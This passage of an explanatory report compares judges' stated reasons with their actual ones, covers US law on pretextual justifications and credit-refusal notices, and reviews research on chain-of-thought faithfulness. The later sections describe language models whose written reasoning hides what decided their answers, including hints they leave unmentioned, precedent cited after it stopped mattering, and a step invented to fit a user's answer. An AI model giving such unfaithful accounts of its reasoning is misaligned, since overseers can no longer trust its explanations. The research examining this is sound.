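The finding about sympathy is less secure. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a more ordinary case, and the judges did not favour the more sympathetic party. A woman had been badly hurt in a friend's car, and the judges had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed her damages. Nebraska law allowed her $750,000 for pain and similar losses, while Kansas law capped such awards at $250,000.

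In the Wyoming version, a fixed rule required judges to apply the law of the state where the accident happened. In the South Dakota version, a looser standard called for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, which the researchers took to be the state where both friends lived. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the decisions. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that the judges reached the legally expected result only 52% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

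Only 31% of the judges chose Kansas law, with its cap on compensation, but 46% would have if they had all followed the law. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation. If so, their written reasons hid this, because most of the opinions did not mention how much she would lose under the cap. But Posner and Saran proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the experiment was not designed to test it.

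Posner and Saran also doubt that every departure was a mistake. South Dakota's standard requires judges to weigh several connections, and one judge who chose Kansas law noted that the accident, the car rental and the plaintiff's medical treatment were all in Kansas. Those may have been the judge's real reasons. Kansas law imposed the cap, so a wish to avoid it cannot explain the decision.

In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) generalize from such disagreements, arguing that when neither the law nor the irrelevant factors in an experiment explain most of the variation in decisions, the rest could come from either legal or irrelevant factors. Two judges who read the same standard differently are disagreeing about law, even if the experimenter records one of them as wrong. The experiments make a good case that citing a precedent is weak evidence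 that it influenced the judge, but they do not establish that sympathy, or any other single hidden motive, is usually what did.

### How to justify either result

Most of these opinions would probably pass legal review. In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) used experiments with serving Chinese judges to study how judges justify decisions that improper factors have influenced. They first confirmed that factors outside the law could influence the judges, and then examined the reasoning in the biased decisions.

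The judges suited their reasoning to the result by varying how they interpreted legal standards and concepts, whether they applied a law, whether they found that one event had caused another, whether they considered harm foreseeable, and what they concluded from the same facts. Suppose a customer slips on a shop's wet step. One judge could write that reasonable care required a warning sign, that the water caused the fall, and that the owner should have foreseen it. Another could write that anyone can see a wet step, that worn shoes caused the fall, and that nobody could have expected it.

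A trained reader might accept either opinion, so an opinion's passing legal review is little evidence that its result is right. The freedom to justify either result also weakens Frank's filter. If a judge can nearly always find an acceptable argument for the first hunch, the need to find one will seldom change the decision. Liu and Li doubt that requiring judges to give reasons guarantees transparent judging.

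### The same cases given to language models

Law students followed the law more closely than the judges did. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the war crimes appeal to 91 students at elite US law schools. The precedent influenced the students' decisions, but the defendant's traits did not. Posner and Saran later gave the appeal to GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, replacing the longest documents with summaries.

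GPT-4o behaved like the students. When the precedent supported conviction, it upheld Horvat's conviction in all 25 runs and Vuković's in 24. With the same precedent, the judges upheld all of Vuković's convictions but only 40% of Horvat's. The model cited precedent in 99% of its rationales, and changing the precedent did change its decisions. On this evidence, its references to precedent were more accurate reports of what affected its decisions than the judges' references were of theirs.

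The match no longer held when the instructions changed. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account, the defendant's character still had no significant effect, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. The model nevertheless cited precedent in 89% of its rationales, so anyone who read only the rationales would have had little reason to suspect that the precedent had stopped making a difference.

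In another variation, the researchers asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. Its assessments now varied with the defendant's character, but its rationales never mentioned sympathy. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it kept upholding Horvat's conviction but changed its reasons, writing about the realities of modern warfare.

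Posner and Saran ran GPT-5 on the car accident case 200 times with the full set of documents. It chose the legally expected state every time, across all eight versions of the case, and its opinions were accurate and clear. This is much stronger evidence than a single good opinion, because the stated legal test correctly predicted how the answer would change whenever the facts or the forum did. But the evidence covers only one type of case, and two different internal procedures could produce the same 200 answers.

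The results for GPT-4.1, an earlier model, show why the variations are necessary. It was right in every South Dakota run and wrong in every Wyoming run. Posner and Saran suggest that it favoured the law of the state where both friends lived, whatever the governing rule. In South Dakota, that preference gives the same answer as the correct legal test. Someone who tested the model only there could have read a correct opinion after every decision and expected it to do equally well in Wyoming.

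Posner suspects that models learn what he calls the "official story" of judging. Their training texts include opinions in which judges present themselves as following the law, but not the motives the judges left out. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he also said in a 2026 lecture that it is unclear whether a model's stated reasons motivate its decisions.

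### Reasons to order in Shenzhen

A court in Shenzhen, China, has turned the sequence Hutcheson described into a working procedure. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) describe how the judge makes an initial decision, a language model writes reasoning to support it, and the judge revises that reasoning to produce the final judgment. They expect the pattern to last even as models improve, because judges will remain accountable for the decisions.

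The model's draft is a post hoc rationale by design, since the model is given the outcome before it writes. The draft could still be faithful if the judge explains what settled the case and the model writes that up. If the judge supplies only the outcome and the case file, the draft can match the judge's actual reasons only by coincidence. The judge might correct it when revising, or might come to believe that a well-written argument had been the reason all along, as people did with the wrong photograph.

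The procedure may also remove a safeguard. Hutcheson and Frank assumed that judges had to build the argument themselves, and a judge who struggles to do so has a reason to reconsider. Judges struggle less often when a model can draft a competent argument for either side. Liu and Li warn that the exchange could amplify errors and biases by reinforcing what the judge already believed. Their experiment with judges gave mixed evidence, so the danger is plausible but not established.

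Zheng (2026), in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reports that the system now covers 85 judicial procedures, from filing a case to preparing documents, and that courts in dozens more Chinese cities will introduce it. According to the Shenzhen court, its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in the previous year. The court's figures don't show how many of those judgments began as a model's draft, or how much the judges changed. But at about three cases every working day, a judge has little time to ask whether the drafted reasons are the ones that decided the case.

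## When does the law demand the actual reason, and when will any good reason do?

Courts regularly review decisions whose stated reasons may not be the ones that produced them. For some decisions, American judges ask only whether a good reason exists, even if nobody had it in mind at the time. For others, they ask why the decision-maker acted, and they don't accept a better reason thought of later. The actual reason tends to matter when the law leaves the choice to somebody other than the reviewing court, or when the law forbids acting for a particular reason.

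### Where any good reason will do

Congress required cable television operators to obtain local franchises, but exempted systems that served only buildings under common ownership and used no public right-of-way. Some operators who used a rooftop satellite dish to serve separately owned buildings complained that the law treated them differently for no good reason. A federal appeals court could not think of a good reason, so it asked the Federal Communications Commission for one. The Commission replied that it was "unaware of any desirable policy or other considerations" behind the distinction, apart from those a judge on the panel had suggested. The appeals court then held that part of the law unconstitutional.

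In *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision and supplied two possible reasons of its own. Subscribers with a common landlord could bargain together and so might need less protection. On a block of separately owned buildings, the first operator to install a dish could connect the neighbours for the price of some cable, while a rival would have to pay for another dish. The justices did not find that Congress had thought of either reason. They held that it did not matter whether Congress had, because a legislature need not state its reasons.

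This test, called rational-basis review, applies to most economic and social legislation. *Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999) quotes the case as requiring a challenger to "negative every conceivable basis which might support" the law. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the U.S. Supreme Court's result in that case, but in a separate opinion he called the test "tantamount to no review at all", since almost any law could pass it. If he was right, passing the test is hardly any evidence that a law is wise, and no evidence of why Congress enacted it. The majority wanted the test to keep judges from second-guessing legislators, not to show whether a law is wise or why it was enacted. Legislators may also vote for the same bill for many different reasons.

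The Court took a similar approach to traffic stops in *Whren v. United States* (1996). Plainclothes drug officers in Washington became suspicious of a truck that waited at a stop sign for more than 20 seconds. It then turned without signalling and drove off fast. The officers stopped it and saw bags of crack cocaine in a passenger's hands. The defendants argued that the traffic violations were a pretext for a drug search, but the justices unanimously upheld the stop. EBSCO's *Whren v. United States* explains that they held that probable cause for any traffic violation is enough, whatever the officers' motives.

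*"Driving While Black" and All Other Traffic Offenses* (Harris, 1997) criticises the decision for approving alarming police practices. Most drivers eventually break some traffic rule, so an officer who wants to stop a particular driver need only follow and wait. The violation makes the stop lawful but does little to explain why the officer chose that driver. The Court still allowed a separate claim that officers enforced the law selectively by race, and that claim depends on the actual reason for the stop.

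Appeal courts also usually uphold a correct judgment even if the trial judge gave the wrong reason for it. Suppose a judge dismisses a claim because nobody signed the contract. The appeal court finds a signature, but also finds from undisputed dates that the claimant sued a year too late. The dismissal stands, because sending the case back would only waste time. But if the alternative ground depends on a disputed fact that a jury must decide, the appeal court cannot decide that fact itself.

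### Agencies must stand on their own reasons

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter set out this rule about appeals to explain why government agencies are different. The managers of a utility company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares for about $328,000 while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. The shares would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert these shares as other shareholders could, and required them to surrender the shares for the purchase price plus 4% interest.

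The Commission said it was applying principles courts had already established for people in positions of trust. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not forbid the purchases. The Commission's lawyers then made a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganisation and the Commission knew from experience how they could abuse this. Frankfurter accepted that the Commission might have been able to adopt a policy on that basis. But it had not done so, and the Court had to judge it by "what the Commission did, not by what it might have done".

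An appeal court can correct a trial judge's legal reasoning because answering legal questions is its job, but it cannot make a policy choice that Congress gave to an agency. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* argues that the *Chenery* rule therefore rests on more than distrust of agencies' lawyers.

Justice Hugo Black dissented, complaining that the Commission could do the same thing again just by using more words. He was largely right. When the case came back in 1947, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Commission had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and this time upheld the decision.

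*Chenery* therefore requires an agency to adopt its reasons officially and take responsibility for them, but it does not ensure that those reasons caused the decision. The Commission may have sincerely reconsidered the matter, or it may have looked for arguments for a result it had already chosen. Judges normally don't ask which it did. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court had said that judges should not probe the mental processes of an official who decides a case, just as nobody may probe a judge's.

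### The census case

Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross announced in March 2018 that the 2020 census would ask everyone about citizenship. He wrote in a memo that the Department of Justice had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Ross told Congress under oath that he had acted "solely" on that request, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*.

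The memo was reasonably argued. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Census Bureau recommended using other agencies' records instead of a citizenship question, because some noncitizens might not respond to a census that included one. Ross answered that the records were missing for more than 10% of the population. He also judged the evidence about response rates too limited to settle the matter, and decided to use both the records and the question.

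States, cities and campaign groups sued, and the government eventually added more than 12,000 pages to the official record. Emails showed that Ross and his staff had begun exploring the question soon after he took office in early 2017. They had looked for an agency that would ask for the data and persuaded the Department of Justice to do so.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the main opinion. According to Willamette Law Online's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the four other conservatives joined him in finding that the evidence before Ross could support his choice. The four liberals joined him in sending the decision back anyway, because the stated reason did not appear to be genuine. Roberts relied on the evidence as a whole; he found "no particular step" in the process defective, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*.

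The details of that evidence matter because an official may start with a preference and later find a sound reason for it. Roberts accepted this, and also accepted that agencies may have unstated reasons as well as stated ones. But Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added* quotes his statement that Commerce had gone "to great lengths to elicit the request from DOJ (or any other willing agency)". This suggests that if the Department of Justice had refused, Ross would probably have kept looking for another agency and another reason, so voting-rights enforcement did not explain why he wanted the question.

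Roberts wrote that agencies must give "genuine justifications" that courts and the public can examine, and that accepting contrived ones would make judicial review an "empty ritual" (The Texas Tribune, *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold*, 2019). Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action as pretextual, and Independent Women's Forum's *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019) endorses his point. The decision was an exception to the rule against probing officials' motives. It required strong evidence of bad faith, and few challengers will obtain 12,000 pages of internal documents to provide it.

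The administration could have returned with a new rationale, as the Commission did in *Chenery*, but the census forms had to go to print, and it gave up within weeks. The New Republic reports that a congressional committee later obtained documents showing that Ross had requested a memo on using the question for apportionment, the division of House seats among the states. He had denied to Congress that apportionment was the reason for his interest.

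### Where acting for the wrong reason is the wrong

Many laws forbid treating people differently because of their race or sex. Someone accused of doing so can't use a good reason that nobody acted on as a defense. In *United States v. Virginia* (1996), the state defended the all-male Virginia Military Institute by arguing that single-sex colleges made its education system more diverse. The Supreme Court accepted that diversity could be a worthy aim but found no persuasive evidence that Virginia had kept women out to pursue it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a justification for treating the sexes differently must be "genuine, not hypothesized or invented *post hoc* in response to litigation".

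The choice of test can therefore decide a case. In *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria but lets them prescribe the same drugs for other conditions. The majority held that the law classified patients by age and medical use rather than by sex. Tennessee therefore needed only a conceivable rational basis, and the Court found one in the uncertainty about the treatments' risks. If the majority had agreed with the dissenters that the law classified by sex, the state would have had to meet the stricter test from the Virginia case.

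Courts test a stated reason more directly in jury selection. Lawyers may reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, but *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) forbids prosecutors from doing so because of race. If the pattern of rejections looks suspicious, the prosecutor must offer a race-neutral reason. The judge then decides whether it is the real one, and how sensible it sounds does not settle the question.

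In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), Texas prosecutors had used their discretionary strikes to remove 10 of the 11 remaining eligible Black prospective jurors. They said they had rejected one, Billy Jean Fields, because of his views on rehabilitation and the death penalty. But they had misdescribed his views, and they had accepted white candidates who expressed more doubts than he did. When the defence pointed out the error, a prosecutor cited the criminal record of Fields's brother instead. The Supreme Court held that a prosecutor must "stand or fall on the plausibility of the reasons he gives", and that judges may not replace a failed reason with one they think of themselves.

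The comparison with white candidates works like a natural experiment. If the prosecutors rejected a candidate for the reason they gave, they should also have rejected white candidates to whom it applied at least as strongly. The test is imperfect because no two candidates differ only in race, but it gives the judge evidence that does not depend on the prosecutors' word.

Courts use similar comparisons in employment cases. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), an employee first presents evidence suggesting discrimination, the employer gives a legitimate reason for its decision, and the employee may then try to show that this reason is a pretext. A false reason does not prove discrimination, since a manager might lie to hide a personal grudge. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court therefore held that a judge who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination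 but does not have to.

An employer also cannot justify a dismissal with a reason it discovered afterwards. The Nashville Banner newspaper dismissed Christine McKennon, who sued for age discrimination. While preparing its defence, the company discovered that she had copied confidential documents, and said it would have dismissed her for that alone. The Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that the employer "could not have been motivated by knowledge it did not have". The discovery could limit her compensation but could not excuse the discrimination.

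In the opposite case, where the reason is real but mistaken, the employer usually wins. Many American courts hold that a manager who dismisses somebody for a theft that never happened has not discriminated if the manager honestly believed in the theft and acted on that belief. In this report's terms, the manager's rationale is faithful but invalid.

### Would the decision have been the same anyway?

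People often act for several reasons at once. Fred Doyle, an untenured teacher in Ohio, phoned a radio station with news of his school's new dress code for teachers. He had also made obscene gestures at pupils. The school board cited both when it declined to rehire him, but the constitution protected only the phone call.

In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court held that Doyle had to show that his call to a radio station was a motivating factor in the school board's decision not to rehire him. The board could then defend itself by proving that it would have made the same decision without the call. In this imagined intervention, the court removes the forbidden reason, keeps everything else the same, and asks whether the outcome changes.

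The board could not succeed just by showing that the gestures were a good enough reason to let him go. *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) concerned a woman whose accounting firm had not made her a partner. The main opinion repeated an earlier warning that proving the same decision "would have been justified" is not the same as proving that it "would have been made".

Suppose a manager dismisses an employee who is often late and whose religion the manager dislikes. There are four possibilities.

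| What moved the manager | Dismissed if late but of another religion? | Dismissed if punctual but of this religion? | Has the employer a same-decision defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lateness | Yes | No | It doesn't need one |
| Only the religion | No | Yes | No |
| Either would have been enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both were needed | No | No | No |

The third row raises the same problem as the woman who had two good reasons to believe that a shop was closed. Removing either reason alone changes nothing, so the test implies that neither made a difference, even though the manager would have dismissed a punctual employee out of prejudice. Congress dealt with this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which makes an employer liable if religion, race or sex was a motivating factor in its decision. If the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, it doesn't have to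 pay damages or take the employee back, but a court can still find that it broke the law.

The test also depends on what else changes along with the factor in question. In a case about the dismissal of gay and transgender employees, the Supreme Court said that courts should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The two sides in *Skrmetti* disagreed less about this test than about what counts as one change. Both applied it to a girl who wants drug treatment for unwanted facial hair. The dissenters imagined a boy who wanted to lose his facial hair for the same reason, because it didn't match his sex as he understood it, and noted that the law would refuse him the drugs. The majority replied that this changes the diagnosis as well as the sex. A boy with a permitted diagnosis, such as precocious puberty, could still get the drugs.

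Nobody can rerun the original decision, so courts rely on other evidence. A manager's testimony about what he would have done is weak evidence, for the same reasons that people's explanations of their past choices are unreliable. How he treated other employees who were just as late is better evidence.

### Arguments for either side

These tests concern the cause of a decision. A court's own decisions raise a further difficulty, because a legally acceptable opinion may be weak evidence that the result is right.

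Canons are rules for interpreting statutes. In *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision* (1950), the legal realist Karl Llewellyn concluded that there were "two opposing canons on almost every point". He listed 28 pairs, each with a "thrust" for one side and a "parry" for the other. For example, one thrust is that a statute cannot go beyond its text, and the parry is that courts may go beyond the text to achieve the statute's purpose.

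For example, either result in an 1892 US Supreme Court case could have rested on a recognised canon of interpretation. Congress had forbidden employers to bring in foreigners under contract for "labor or service of any kind", and a New York church had hired a pastor from England. The wording covered the pastor. The law also listed exceptions, such as actors, singers and lecturers, and a familiar canon holds that listing some exceptions rules out others. But the Court unanimously sided with the church, reasoning that Congress had wanted to stop the import of cheap manual labour.

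An acceptable opinion is good evidence for a result only if judges would have struggled to write one for the opposite result. When each side has a canon of interpretation to rely on, judges could probably have written an equally careful opinion for the other side, even if the one they wrote has no errors.

Critics such as Antonin Scalia replied that many of Llewellyn's pairs do not conflict. A rule and its exception can look contradictory in a list, but the facts of a case may show which applies. Llewellyn was also writing about appeals. People tend to settle disputes that have an obvious answer, so a disproportionate share of the cases that reach appeal courts have good arguments on both sides. His point is therefore stronger for the opinions that lawyers study most than for law as a whole. Readers can learn more by comparing a majority opinion with a dissent than by checking either alone,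 because each side's judges have a reason to expose what the other side left out.

### Explaining automated decisions

Ana and Ben's bank could have applied either an income rule or a postcode rule, and a letter citing income would have justified Ana's loan under either. But when a lender refuses somebody, American law requires it to give the actual reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, and the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to accurately describe the "factors actually considered or scored". If the bank turned Ben down because of his postcode, it has to tell him so and cannot substitute a more respectable reason. An accurate notice can also alert him to possible discrimination.

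The commentary goes further for credit-scoring systems. A lender must disclose the actual reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender may not leave out any principal reason or merely say that the applicant's score was too low.

Even so, the commentary allows several ways of choosing the principal reasons, and they can give different results. A lender may compare the applicant's scores with the averages for applicants who barely pass or with the averages for all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for income and 10 for length of credit history. If applicants who barely pass average 26 and 20, the bigger shortfall is in credit history, by 10 points to 6. But if all applicants average 34 and 22, the bigger shortfall is in income, by 14 to 12. Both reasons describe the real scoring system, but they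 suggest different things for the applicant to improve. With more complex models, lenders often use attribution tools to pick out the reasons, so the notice can be only as accurate as the tool.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders in 2022 that they could not excuse vague notices by saying that their algorithms were too complex to explain. In 2025 the Bureau withdrew many of its guidance documents, and in November it proposed changes to Regulation B that concerned discrimination claims and special lending programmes rather than the contents of notices. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the Bureau cannot abolish it by changing its guidance or regulation.

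European law reaches a similar result through data protection. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy enough. The General Data Protection Regulation entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result.

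The judges ruled that giving the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because the customer might not understand it. They suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the customer's personal data had been different. If the company wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

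The suggestion amounts to reporting an intervention, which is harder to fake than a list of plausible reasons. But a single result can still mislead. Ben's bank might truthfully tell him that he would have got the loan with a higher income, even though it rejected him because applicants from his postcode have to earn twice as much as others. He would learn how to get a loan without learning about the rule that most affected him. To discover that rule, he would also need to know what the bank would have decided if his postcode alone had been different.

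### Do judges owe their real reasons?

Judges have no equivalent duty when they write opinions, or at least none that anyone enforces. Legal scholars disagree about whether judges have a moral duty to report what actually persuaded them.

The philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that legal realists such as Jerome Frank had confused how judges reach decisions with how they justify them. Like Popper on science, he thought it did not matter if a judge started from a hunch, as long as the judge could justify the result properly. On this view, an opinion is a public argument for using the state's power. The losing party can challenge the argument on appeal, and later courts follow it rather than whatever was in the judge's mind. A stated reason can also constrain the judge in future cases even if it did not affect this one, much as the vegetarian's ethical explanation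 may eventually govern what he eats.

Asking judges for their actual reasons also raises practical difficulties. Five judges who join one opinion may each have a different reason for agreeing with its result, and reporting all five in full would give lower courts much less guidance, even if the judges knew their own reasons, which they may not.

David Shapiro argued in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) that judges should be honest about their reasons, because precedents and statutes can't restrain judges who feel free to believe one thing about them and write another. The experiments on judges strengthen this argument, because changing the precedent often made little difference to decisions that cited it. If a judge's real concern is that a cap on damages is unjust, but the opinion discusses only which state's law applies, the losing party can't answer that concern, and the opinion gives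 the legislature no reason to reconsider the cap.

Micah Schwartzman's *Judicial Sincerity* (2008) takes a position between these two. It distinguishes candour, which means disclosing everything relevant, from sincerity, which means not giving reasons that one does not believe. A judge who starts with a hunch and then finds a legal argument she considers sufficient is sincere, even if her opinion leaves out the hunch. She would be insincere if she gave an argument she thought was bad but expected to survive an appeal. Sincerity seems a reasonable minimum, because judges can usually tell whether they believe an argument even if they cannot tell whether it led them to their decision.

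Sincerity is enough when others can redo the work. An appeal court can examine an argument about what a statute means afresh, without knowing what the judge was thinking. Sincerity is less satisfactory for a criminal sentence or a finding about a witness's honesty, where appeal courts defer to the trial judge because they cannot easily make the judgment themselves. Under *Chenery*, agencies cannot rely on reasons they did not adopt, because the choice was theirs to make, and the same argument applies to a trial judge's discretion. Yet a defendant who suspects that the stated reasons do not fully explain his sentence can rarely obtain the judge's emails, and cannot require the judge to explain why a similar offender received a lighter sentence.

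## When a language model writes sound steps before its answer, did the steps produce it?

Researchers can have a language model answer the same question thousands of times, changing its stated reasons to see what happens to its answer. They can't test a judge this way, because a judge cannot decide the same case afresh with one fact changed. A chain of thought comes before the answer, unlike the account of carrying in 36 + 59, so it could be the cause. But the model's activations may also have determined the answer before it wrote a word.

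Researchers have planted hints in questions to see whether the steps mention them, damaged the steps to see whether the answer changes, and asked questions in both their original and reversed forms to see whether the answers are compatible. Many of the best-known results come from chains of steps with a mistake that a careful reader could find, so they are weaker evidence about sound chains.

### Planting a hint in the question

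In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues wrote multiple-choice prompts in which the correct option in the example questions was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, and wrote detailed reasons for it. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but the position of the options never appeared in the models' steps. Both models are long out of date, though researchers still use the design.

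Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They planted an answer in the prompt as a hint. When the models adopted that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. James Chua and Owain Evans (2025) got 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. The difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 figures suggests that the result depends heavily on the choice of hints and the scoring method.

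*Lie to Me* shows how much the scoring method matters. A Claude Sonnet model judged whether chains of thought acknowledged their hints and put the overall rate at 69.7%, while a program that combined text matching with other language models put it at 82.6%. The two methods disagreed most about hints that invited the model to agree with the user, but they ranked the tested models in much the same order. The study dates from March 2026, so neither figure describes models released since.

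Experiments in which a hint points a model to a wrong answer show that a plausible chain of reasoning can leave out what decided the answer. But a chain that supports a wrong answer must contain a false statement or a bad inference, so a thorough check would reject it. These experiments therefore don't show how often valid chains leave out what decided the answer. A correct hint could influence a model in the same way, and the chain might then contain no mistake.

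In the cosine problem from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 0.8 as the cosine because multiplying it by 5 gives 4, the answer the user had suggested. The multiplication is correct, so only a reader who calculates the cosine will find the fault. The written 0.8 may also have helped to produce the written 4, so an answer can depend on a step that the model wrote to fit that answer.

### Does silence about a hint make a chain unfaithful?

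In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that a chain can omit a hint and still describe part of how the model reached its answer. A short text has to leave out most of what happens in a large network, so they would call many of these chains incomplete rather than unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, using hints such as a Stanford professor's supposed opinion. At least 80% of the chains that ended in the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

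They then tested whether these silent chains had any effect, using a method called causal mediation analysis, which combines prompts and chains in different ways. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10% when it has the plain prompt and the chain it wrote for that prompt. Adding the hint but keeping the chain raises the probability to 30%, so the hint has a direct effect of 20 points. Going back to the plain prompt, but pasting in the chain that the model wrote after seeing the hint, raises the probability to 40%. The hint therefore has an effect of 30 points through the chain. (These numbers are illustrative.)

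With the professor's hint, the effect through the chain was clearly above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. When the hint was in a metadata tag instead, the direct effect was generally larger. Some of the hint's effect on the answer therefore passed through the silent chains, at least in these models.

This is good evidence against the view that a chain which omits a hint plays no part in producing the answer. But it doesn't make the chain a good explanation, because a hint could also influence the answer through the invented 0.8. A reader of such a chain learns some of the steps but not that the answer would have been different if the professor had given a different opinion. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

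Another of Zaman and Srivastava's experiments is less convincing. They had models answer each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of several chains would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, the chance was close to 90% with 16 chains. They take this to mean that the models had too little room to mention everything. But the experiment gave the models more chains, not more room in each one. If each chain has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, but a user normally sees only one chain.

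Zaman and Srivastava reply that luck would have raised the rate similarly for every kind of hint, but it hardly rose for hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares. The rate could also hardly rise if each attempt had almost no chance of mentioning those hints. They acknowledge that the language model they used to detect mentions missed more than two-thirds of them.

### Cutting and corrupting the steps

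A more direct way to test whether the steps matter is to change them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut a model's steps short or inserted mistakes into them. In one question, 30% of Huhulians own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to work out what percentage of all Huhulians have at least four. It multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its steps to 20%, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

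The steps clearly influenced the model's answer. But the altered step does not fully explain the new answer, because the correct option, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6% than the one the model chose.

The results varied greatly by subject. On three sets of science questions, mostly at school level, having the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to depend less on their chains. On seven of the eight sets of questions, having the chain changed the answer more often for a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) than for one with 175 billion. These models are now outdated, but later experiments have also found large differences between tasks.

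A step may have helped produce an answer even if the model gives the same answer without it. Barez and colleagues describe a model that writes 144 = 12 × 12 and then gives the square root of 144 as 12. If researchers delete the step, the model still answers 12, perhaps because it has also memorised the fact. Similarly, a manager with two sufficient reasons to dismiss someone would still have done so if one of the reasons had been absent. A changed answer can also mislead, because the model may handle damaged text badly.

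Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured changes in confidence, which can reveal the effect of a step even when the answer stays the same. They started with chains that led to correct answers, corrupted one step and removed everything after it. They then calculated

score = 100 × (original lead − new lead) / size of original lead

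where the lead is how far the model favours the right answer over the best wrong one. If the lead falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. If it rises to 6, the score is −50, meaning that the model favours the right answer more strongly after the damage.

| Model | School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (PrOntoQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 21 |
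| Gemma 2 9B | 61 | −52 |

All three models got at least 99% of both kinds of problem right, so these differences did not show in their accuracy. The results bear more directly on sound chains than most hint experiments do, because the original chains were clean and ended in correct answers. Gemma 2 9B could evidently solve the logic puzzles without the steps it wrote, but its arithmetic depended on them.

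Ye and colleagues also report that steps have the most influence 70–85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little. This finding is less well supported. They define the "reasoning horizon" as the step whose corruption has the greatest effect, so every later step has a smaller effect by definition. In two of their nine combinations of model and task, the peak was the last step.

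They also acknowledge that a low score may only mean that earlier steps were enough to reach the answer. In one problem, a woman sells 9 eggs at $2 each. Once the model has written 9 × 2 = 18, it may not need a sentence repeating that she makes $18, even if it needed every step before that.

### Asking a question both ways round

Hints and inserted mistakes are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful chains in answers to ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). For example, they asked whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. One answer should be yes and the other no. They wrote 7,400 such pairs and had each model answer every question ten times.

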